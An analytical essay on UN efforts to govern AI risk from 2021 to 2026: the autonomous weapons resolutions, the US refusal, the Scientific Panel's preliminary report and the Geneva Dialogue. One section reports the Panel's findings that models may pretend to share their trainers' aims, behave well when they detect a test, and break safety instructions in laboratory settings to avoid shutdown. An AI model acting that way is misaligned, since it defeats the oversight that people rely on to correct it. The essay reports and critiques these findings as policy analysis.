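The campaign against autonomous weapons is a test of this, because its supporters tried both procedures. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus. In December 2021 they failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed.

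Nearly three years later, the talks were still stuck. The chair had circulated a draft in July 2024. In August, ten states, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, proposed their own, which would have tied the use of such weapons to existing humanitarian law. The session ended without progress, according to DENIC.

By then the campaign's supporters had also gone to the General Assembly, where they did not need Russia's consent. Austria led a resolution co-sponsored by Costa Rica, Mexico, the Philippines and others. The Assembly adopted it in December 2023 as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China abstained. A second Austrian-led resolution, 79/62, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

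States from the Global South cast most of these votes. The UN's Western and Eastern European groups together have only 52 members, so at least 100 of the 152 votes in 2023 came from elsewhere. Developing countries had also done much of the preparation. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September. Like the warning about frontier AI, the warning about autonomous weapons had come largely from Western campaigners and scientists, but governments in the Global South had adopted it, with exceptions such as India and Mali.

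The campaigners made modest gains. The first resolution led to a report from Guterres, who repeated his call for states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Through the second, members arranged consultations open to all states in New York in 2025. On the four grades of ground, the campaigners won attention, wording and a limited process, but no obligation on anyone.

The votes did not end the deadlock in Geneva either. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported that the UN had put off discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru. The report is one sentence long and omits who made the decision and which talks it affects, so it needs confirmation. It is at least consistent with Guterres's speech to the Security Council that week, in which he was still asking for urgent negotiations to begin. According to the same outlet, Russia's ambassador to the UN had earlier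 said he saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

### What a vote could have done for the risk advocates

The weapons case shows that procedure matters a good deal. Some of the states that stopped action in Geneva also opposed it in New York, where they lost by more than a hundred votes. If advocates of action on frontier AI risk had found a sponsor like Austria and put a text to the vote, they might have obtained a report or consultations devoted to catastrophic risk, either of which would have been more than they got from the Compact.

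But the weapons campaigners had spent about ten years building a majority before they called a vote, using regional conferences and a single demand that a foreign ministry could grasp quickly. Their moral objection did not depend on a forecast. In 2024 no government was doing comparable work on frontier AI risk. A vote that year might have produced a text much like the July resolution on capacity-building, since the group of countries with the most votes had shown what it wanted. The two cases are similar in procedure but not in support, and the difference in support may explain more of the outcome.

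A majority also cannot secure the cooperation of the states that matter most. The United States voted for the first two weapons resolutions, but both it and Russia voted against the third in November 2025, when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 156 votes to 5. Nothing stops either country from building the weapons. The problem would be worse for frontier AI, because few countries have frontier companies. A text that passed by 150 votes without the support of the United States and China could instruct UN staff to study the danger, but it would reach almost none of the laboratories where the danger might arise.

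## 2025: A new resolution, a call for red lines and the United States' refusal

The United States was still working through the UN on AI at the end of 2024. That December it hosted the Security Council's second formal debate on AI. The Stimson Center contrasts the US approach then with the US approach nine months later. Donald Trump returned to office between the two, on 20 January 2025, and revoked Biden's order on reporting safety tests the same day. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration.

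The CSIS commentary *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. Their refusal to sign the Paris declaration is also weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk, because the declaration was mainly about access, inclusion and sustainability. The United Kingdom, which had started the summits at Bletchley, did not sign either, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

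### The administration's reasons

The administration explained its position more fully in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, and again on 24 September, when Michael Kratsios addressed the Security Council. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his argument that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". This is partly a safety argument, since a powerful central regulator could itself become a danger.

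According to CSIS, the Action Plan also criticised many efforts by international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. The Inquirer reported that American diplomats repeated the point about authoritarian influence in February 2026, when they opposed the choice of members for the Scientific Panel.

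Washington also had its own plan to spread AI by exporting complete packages of American technology, which friendly governments could use to build what Kratsios called "sovereign AI ecosystems". Countries that bought American systems would tend to adopt American standards too, without anyone having to negotiate them at the UN.

Kratsios also dismissed the advocates' main concern, listing "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the "ideological fixations" that he said stood in the way of progress. Many developing countries cared a great deal about social equity and climate change.

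The administration had grounds to worry about Chinese influence. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with the Group of 77 in the Compact negotiations to promote state-centred governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. But staying away does little to reduce that influence, and CSIS thought China was ready to fill the gap left by the United States.

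The remark about existential risk is harder to defend, because Kratsios gave no argument for it. The Action Plan also told federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help someone develop biological weapons. The administration therefore took at least misuse seriously and preferred to deal with it domestically.

Sources differ on a word that affects how much Kratsios rejected. In the transcript, he "totally" rejects efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI", and the United Nations' press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has the same words. CSIS and the Stimson Center quote him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance". The transcript's wording leaves room for looser forms of global governance, but the other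 version fits the rest of the speech better, since he said that the way forward lay in the sovereignty of nations and cooperation among statesmen, not in "bureaucratic management".

### Eight months of drafting

A month before that speech, the United States had let the General Assembly create two new bodies for AI governance. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating them, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The American delegation could have asked for a vote, as it did the same morning on the text about the Commonwealth of Independent States.

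In the Compact, members had promised a scientific panel and a dialogue but had left most practical questions open. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation in January, five readings of the zero draft and four later revisions. Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77, according to a statement by the group (2025).

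As with the Compact, the earliest text was the most favourable to the risk advocates. In February the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised what the co-facilitators had heard. In it, the Panel would look ahead to future developments and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Negotiators had already cut an early warning role from the Compact, and the zero draft of March omitted it again. That draft had only "timely and adaptive outputs", although the Panel would still assess AI's capabilities as well as its risks. Both provisions were gone by the second revision, on 4 June.

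The Panel's remaining task was to summarise existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for this limit on behalf of business in its response to the zero draft (ICC, 2025), though others may have wanted it too. Losing the word "capabilities" was a smaller setback than it may appear, because the Panel can hardly assess a model's risks without considering what the model can do.

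The negotiators spent more effort on who would choose the experts. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the Panel, and the Assembly would have elected another 40, divided equally among the UN's regional groups, to advise them. Civil society groups objected in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that the elected committee might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested putting industry and civil society on separate advisory councils instead of on the Panel itself.

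In May the co-facilitators proposed a single panel of 40 instead, which an independent committee would appoint. States would elect half the committee's members and the Secretary-General would choose the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In June the co-facilitators dropped the committee and proposed that the Secretary-General draw up a list of panel members for the Assembly to approve. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by a human rights organisation, called the June draft "a clear regression" because it gave governments more say.

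### What the Group of 77 obtained

The Group of 77 and China were also unhappy with the June draft, but for other reasons. Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June that the bloc could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that gave priority to helping developing countries with AI policy, laws and regulation. The co-facilitators issued a third revision a week later.

The third revision contained much more for developing countries. The June draft had described the Dialogue's topic on capacity in only two words, "capacity gaps". The third revision expanded that topic to cover access to AI applications and training in high-performance computing. The co-facilitators also added a topic on open-source software, open data and open models, a paragraph directing the two bodies' work towards capacity-building, and a plan for a separate resolution on AI governance.

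These changes match what the group was asking for, though the timing does not prove that its objection produced all of them. They also show how a large bloc can use the need for consensus to gain influence without forcing a vote. No delegation is on record as withholding support over catastrophic risk, so the co-facilitators had no similar reason to restore the early warning role.

The group lost some of what it wanted. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the planned resolution on AI governance was contentious. In the fourth revision, the UN General Assembly's drafters replaced it with a negotiated declaration that companies and civil society could also endorse. The final text provides only for consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session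 that opens in September 2027.

The last of these changes followed another silence procedure. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) had told delegations in a letter of 4 June that they intended to use one. They circulated the fourth revision on 17 July and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The text members adopted in August was different, so someone probably objected, but no public document identifies them.

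### What the two bodies may do

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General invites experts to apply and recommends 40, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must consider expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, which the June draft had only encouraged them to do. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

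They write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs if they think these necessary. They can therefore report on loss of control or dangerous capabilities, but may not tell governments what to do about either.

The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source models and "robust human oversight", a phrase carried over from the Compact. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. It meets for at most two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

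Both bodies must keep to the non-military domain, a limit that became stricter during the talks. In the third revision, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The final text keeps that wording and adds that the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are "limited to" it. Chatham House asks how this will work for technology with both civilian and military uses. It is unclear, for example, what the Panel could write about an armed force that uses a commercial model to find weaknesses in another country's power grid.

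The UN also has little money for the work. The Secretary-General must support both bodies within existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Chatham House reported that some experts feared for the bodies' independence if technology firms helped fund them. It judged the two bodies "mostly powerless" overall, but thought they could help set the global agenda on AI.

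The risk advocates had asked for a UN scientific assessment and got one that would cover their subject among many others. This was their most substantial gain at the UN so far, but they got no sentence recognising catastrophic risk, no inspectors and no prohibitions.

### A report on artificial general intelligence and a call for red lines

Two groups of experts asked for much more that year. In May an expert panel published *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, chaired the panel. Other members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Xue Lan of Tsinghua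 University in Beijing.

They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and might escape human control. They urged the Assembly to hold a session on the subject and proposed four measures: a global observatory to track progress and give warnings, a certification scheme for safe systems, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needed a new agency. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most detailed rules to later agreements, like the 1992 convention on climate change.

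Former presidents have no vote in the Assembly, so a government would have had to take up these proposals. The drafts of resolution 79/325 give no sign that any government did. Neither the three revisions from June and July nor the final text mentions artificial general intelligence, a convention or an agency.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly's annual debate. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led the call. Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced it at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and scientists such as Bengio and Hinton.

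The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. They did not specify the red lines, though the organisers suggested examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but governments would have had about 15 months to settle the list, define each prohibited act and agree on how to check compliance. By comparison, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had already lasted 11 years.

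UN members did almost nothing in response to the call. Bengio mentioned it in his briefing to the Security Council two days later, but none of the 26 governments that spoke that day referred to it. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, there was still no international agreement on red lines.

### The Security Council debate of 24 September

The Republic of Korea held the Council presidency that month, and its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the meeting. He borrowed Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub, which he said might become a companion or "a predator that devours us". He said that if AI did bring about humanity's downfall, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common norms.

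Guterres set four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent rules, reliable information in conflicts, and access to AI for poorer countries. He had spoken of "existential risks" at the Council's first meeting on AI, but none of these priorities was about frontier AI escaping control. The second briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, asked for smaller and cheaper models that serve more languages, and said global access should be the guiding aim.

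Bengio made the risk advocates' case to the Council, saying that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten, if current trends continued. He said scientists still did not know how to build systems that would always follow instructions and avoid harming people. He described three dangers from the International AI Safety Report: concentration of power, malicious use and loss of human control. He wanted governments to prepare for an irreversible loss of control even if its probability was small.

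His warning suited his audience because it began with the power that AI could give to a few companies and countries, a problem that many governments in the room already recognised. He warned against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty" to companies, and asked that everyone share AI's benefits. He also proposed more work on ways to verify agreements through both software and hardware, so that rival states could check one another's promises. Diplomats had heard little about this idea.

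African leaders spoke more about concentrated power than about losing control of AI. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data of the communities most affected. The Stimson Center also attributes this phrase to Guyana, but it does not appear in the transcript of the Guyanese minister's speech. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that it refused to become a "lab rat" for AI.

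Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, gave the historical reason for this anger when he said that Africans had suffered after earlier inventions, such as gunpowder and the ships that carried them into slavery. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with so much power. Mohamud asked the Council to monitor emerging AI threats and support early warning systems. A framework of the kind Kabba described could also restrain frontier developers, although neither man was asking for protection from a superintelligence.

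Two other developing countries came closer to what the advocates wanted. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, independent audits of AI systems and public scrutiny of the companies that build large models. Morocco suggested that the Council consider using its resolution 1540 as a model for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution for AI would have created a binding duty concerning misuse. As far as the record shows, Morocco raised the idea without Western prompting. None of the governments that spoke after Morocco that day supported or opposed it.

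China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must remain under human control and warned of misuse by terrorists and criminals. He also attacked countries that put "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls, and supported a central role for the UN. He said China would offer developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He did not propose any limit on what Chinese companies could build.

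The British speech was surprisingly modest, given the country's record. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and mentioned new chemical and biological weapons, but the only way forward he saw was "resilience", which meant teaching people to use AI and bringing it safely into society. He did not ask for a treaty, an agency or an international duty to test frontier models. Russia still argued that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, even though its speaker said that an uncontrolled AI race could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future".

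### What the American refusal can explain

The change in American policy came too late to account for the weak wording of 2023 and 2024, and it explains less of 2025 than the tone of Kratsios's speech might suggest. The Assembly established both new bodies seven months after Trump took office, and the Americans did not force a vote. Neither the resolution nor any of the available drafts contains wording on catastrophic risk, so the administration had none to remove.

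No public document shows that the United States asked for the plan for a later resolution on AI governance to be weakened. American pressure may have played a part, since the administration opposed international rule-making and had an obvious reason to prefer "common understandings". But others also had reasons to want the change. Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states, and ICC did not want it drawn into bargaining over text. The Group of 77 had wanted "a clear outcome", so developing countries had more reason to complain about the weaker clause than the risk advocates did.

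The explanation is much stronger for the period after the speech. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part, and CSIS thought that Washington's stance "substantially reduces" the forum's relevance in the near term. The US government had publicly called the idea of existential risk an obstacle to progress, so it would now object to any text that recognised the risk, and it held a veto in the Security Council. Enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, already unlikely before 24 September, became close to impossible, at least for the American companies that led the field.

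Other governments may have found the US refusal convenient. A state can safely call for strong global rules if it knows that the United States will block them, and its speeches alone cannot show whether it would have accepted those rules itself. CSIS describes the United States as alone in its opposition, so no other government needed to explain its own reluctance. But none of the governments that spoke on 24 September said it was holding back because of the United States, and the two most likely to have used the US refusal as an excuse had reasons of their own. China wanted access to technology and an end to export controls, while the United Kingdom had put little effort into UN rules even when the US government was friendly to them.

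American opposition only partly explains the lack of a General Assembly resolution on red lines. A government that wanted one could have drafted it and put it to a vote, as Austria had done on autonomous weapons despite Russia's opposition, but no government is on record as having tried that autumn.

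## February to July 2026: The Scientific Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted against the 40 people whom Guterres had proposed as members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, AP reported, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did Russia, China and many developing countries.

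Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine objected to one of the 40 members, Andrei Neznamov, because he is Russian. AP reported no reason for Paraguay's vote.

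According to Guterres, the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. This answers part of the American complaint by identifying who screened the candidates, but it doesn't explain why these 40 were chosen.

The vote also showed that a majority could easily pass an AI measure over American objections, although this measure only appointed experts who cannot make binding decisions.

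### The Panel as a test of distrust

Half of the members come from the Global South, if the term includes China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Eight are from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Most members are AI specialists.

The panel's experts, who came from 37 countries, elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Both had publicly supported the call for AI red lines, which asked for binding prohibitions. The rules required a balance between developed and developing countries, but not that the co-chairs support the call. The choice therefore counts against the idea that only Westerners took the warning seriously, though governments had no vote on the co-chairs.

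The Panel offers a better test of distrust than anything before it, because all UN members had helped to create it. The test is imperfect because Bengio was still among those delivering the warning, and the Panel's members cited his International AI Safety Report for several of their main points. A suspicious government could therefore say that the UN was repeating a warning first commissioned in London.

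### Loss of control, deception and misuse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This meets the standard used here for wording on catastrophic risk. But no state had to approve the report, so the wording does not represent an agreement among governments.

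The members' concern about loss of control was mainly about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. They wrote that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. Existing oversight cannot reliably catch a model that only pretends to share its trainers' aims, or one that behaves well because it has detected a test. Developers are also using AI to build AI. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents did better than human researchers on work of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Some forecasters expect the use of AI in AI development to speed up progress, which the members thought would make loss of control more likely.

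The members used "deception" to mean that an AI system systematically misleads people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. They wrote that researchers increasingly observe this in practice, and that in laboratory settings AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The members gave no figures for how often models deceive people. For the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, they cited a 2024 review article, which predates the systems in wide use by 2026. Laboratory tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is outside the laboratory.

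The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. The Panel's members described a new model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used the flaw to crash a machine remotely. With help from advanced models, the Firefox browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same ability helps both attackers and defenders, so these figures do not establish which side will gain more.

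The members were less sure about biological risks. They wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the danger and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". They left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse because resolution 79/325 limits them to non-military AI. Governments therefore received an incomplete and uncertain assessment of one of the advocates' main examples of catastrophe.

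### Space and disagreement

These subjects take up roughly six of the report's 39 pages of text. Of the eight general findings, one is about agents and one about the difficulty of measuring AI's capabilities. The other six cover the concentration of AI development, neglected languages, unequal capacity, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. Security shares a chapter with the environment. The word "catastrophic" appears twice, and the report does not mention extinction.

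The Assembly had asked for a broad report, and several of the social harms it covers are already happening, so governments do not need forecasts to act on them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

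The members recorded disagreement about AI's economic effects in some detail. They cited one estimate that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. They also cited a study that found relative job losses among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did nothing similar for loss of control. It gave no estimate of the likelihood and did not mention, as the International AI Safety Report had, that some experts consider loss of control implausible. This is a real omission, because the panel's mandate was to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its members may have found it easier to agree that reliable methods of control are lacking than to agree on the chance of disaster. A sceptical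 diplomat could fairly complain that the panel's report skips the main dispute.

The report still weakens the explanation that disagreement among experts kept the subject out of UN texts. The panel's members came from many countries and specialities, and they reached what they called "broad consensus" on a text that mentions both loss of control and catastrophic outcomes. No member had to endorse every point, but governments could now cite a UN assessment if they wanted to put the risk into a resolution.

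### The limits on policy advice

Because the Panel may not prescribe policy, its members could write that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI, but they could not recommend that governments stop companies from building such systems until the methods exist, or recommend licences, a treaty or an inspection agency. The Panel therefore described the danger but endorsed none of the advocates' main requests.

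The members sometimes stretched this limit. They wrote that the spread of agents "demands action", and that better rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that aim would justify a prohibition, but they did not say who would judge a system's potential or what should happen if a company went ahead. They were more direct about disinformation, calling a move from policing content to regulating system design the "most urgent governance shift required". The mandate alone may therefore not explain their caution about loss of control.

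The co-chairs went further than the report in their own statements. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users. The report does not contain this sentence. It makes the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate instructions, which they could do without causing a disaster. Ressa said that the risks to "our species" were too high, and the report contains no similar statement. allAfrica put "catastrophic harm" in the headline of its interview with the co-chairs, so some readers may have taken Bengio's statement for a finding of the whole Panel.

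His statement is also less informative than it sounds, because science cannot guarantee that any powerful technology is harmless. The report contains a better argument. In medicine and aviation, independent experts assess products to common standards, whereas frontier AI developers largely design their own safety tests and choose much of what governments see. Assurance of safety therefore depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. A government could accept this argument without believing that catastrophe is likely.

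### The Geneva Dialogue

The Panel presented its findings on 6 July at the Geneva Dialogue, which Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired. Delegations from 163 countries took part over two days, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. López told reporters that many states had been "eager to finally have a say" in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

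The Dialogue had four themes. The first two were AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications, and how to bridge AI divides, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. The other two were safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The organisers had settled these themes well before the Panel published its report, so the report could affect what speakers said but not the sessions' topics.

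The most direct evidence of governments' priorities comes from the consultations that began in January, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This fits the explanation that governments cared more about development than about catastrophic risk. It doesn't show whether the Panel changed their minds, because they submitted their views before its report came out. "Safety" is also a broad category, and someone who chose it may have been thinking of children or data leaks.

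Tammsaar described the same concern in his interview with allAfrica, saying that frontier developers were concentrated in the United States and China and that developing countries feared falling too far behind ever to catch up. López noted that some countries were still struggling with connectivity. For these governments, being left without the technology was itself a severe risk.

Guterres came closest to the advocates' position. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society. The Stack reported that he also said humans must make the decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. The outlet saw signs that UN leaders would push for the next Dialogue to start considering a treaty, but doubted that member states agreed with them about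 human control.

### The session on safety

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI took place on 7 July. Its facilitator, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, compared national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with an adapter. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, shows that the opening speakers mostly followed that lead, discussing how to make different countries' rules compatible.

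Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, made the most detailed proposal. She wanted countries to agree before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. Later they could recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. For AI agents, she asked for verifiable identities and an effective way to revoke their permissions. A risk advocate could support all of this, and revocation would help keep an agent under control, but she presented it as a way to make systems accountable across borders.

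Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, recommended building on two existing instruments, the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7. Japan and its partners had compared the Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia and found far more similarities than gaps. Only the seven G7 countries had joined every initiative the Advisory Body counted, so his suggestion would have meant starting from rules that most UN members had not helped to write.

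A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, explained why compatibility between rules is hard to achieve. He said that "transparency" in an international technical standard means that people can explain a model's output, whereas under EU law it means that the company can produce logs and other evidence. His company had tried and failed to use AI to match such requirements automatically. This was useful to anyone who must comply with several sets of rules, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

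The Costa Rican speaker evidently trusted the Panel. She used its figures on how few countries build leading models and own large computing clusters, and she credited its "preliminary scientific assessment" with the count of 118 excluded countries. But she used the Panel's work as evidence of concentration and exclusion, and did not mention its findings on deception or loss of control. A government can trust the Panel and still choose the findings that matter most to it.

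One speech is weak evidence, and delegates had had less than a week to read the report. The speech still fits the priorities explanation better than the distrust explanation. Wider distrust of restrictions could also have persisted with the new Panel as messenger, since the Panel did nothing to reassure latecomers that limits on frontier AI would not be used against them.

Some risk advocates were also in Geneva, where the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a report on extreme AI risks on 6 July. The report proposed safety tests before the release of advanced models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents within about 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. Models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would face extra safety measures. The group did not want a global regulator, which made its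 plan easier for governments to accept. Because the group came from a developing country, calls for frontier AI rules no longer came only from the West.

The think tank acknowledged that India and many other countries in the Global South were focused on fair access. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, made the same observation but argued that the major powers were starting to agree about catastrophic risk. It cited Chinese and Emirati frameworks for frontier risk and new laws in Brazil and South Korea as evidence. If that was right, the advocates in Geneva had to persuade both Washington and the countries that wanted more access to the technology before discussing limits on it.

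### The Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar named four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out, and the table pairs each with the theme it most resembles.

| Theme in Geneva | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and other implications | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access |
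| AI divides | Investment, cooperation, knowledge-sharing and access to technology are essential |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Countries and other groups need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches", and the UN is well placed to bring them together |
| Human rights | Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |

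Capacity, divides, human rights and children all have a clear place, and harm to children is the only specific harm named. Loss of control, deceptive AI, catastrophic harm and frontier AI as a category do not have a clear place, and the word "safe" is missing. Little remains of the safety theme except its subtitle, the compatibility of different countries' approaches.

These four points suggest that López and Tammsaar did not see enough agreement on catastrophic risk to list it, days after a UN panel had warned of it. Participants in Geneva may still have raised the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) noted that the co-chairs also recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

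The two co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and states did not negotiate its wording, so consensus bargaining cannot be the direct cause. But the co-chairs still had reason to be cautious. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they had needed careful political judgement to keep all member states on board, including in designing the themes. Like a consensus text, a list of points on which states converge also favours subjects that nobody strongly opposes.

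Human rights groups also lost firm wording. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, speakers on the human rights panels wanted rights built into AI systems as "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines". In the areas of convergence, rights are to be "considered".

Civil society groups had asked for much more. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs and welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists five prohibitions the groups wanted in the summary: mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Risk advocates could have made the last request themselves, but it came from groups working mainly on human rights.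 This suggests that the two campaigns could have supported each other. None of the five prohibitions appears among the areas of convergence.

### The charge that the UN entrenches concentration

Some critics also thought the Panel had not gone far enough on the power of technology companies. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the Panel's report contradicts itself. Its members warned that a handful of firms in a handful of countries dominate AI, but they also wanted AI to spread quickly in poorer countries. That would require private investment, chips and expertise, much of it from the same firms.

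McNeil wrote that a country might build its own data centre and still run OpenAI's models on Nvidia's chips with Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. It would have more AI but little more control over it. He thought the proposed global fund for AI could make this worse if it relied on contributions from the dominant companies. He also doubted that a panel could be non-political when it had to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk.

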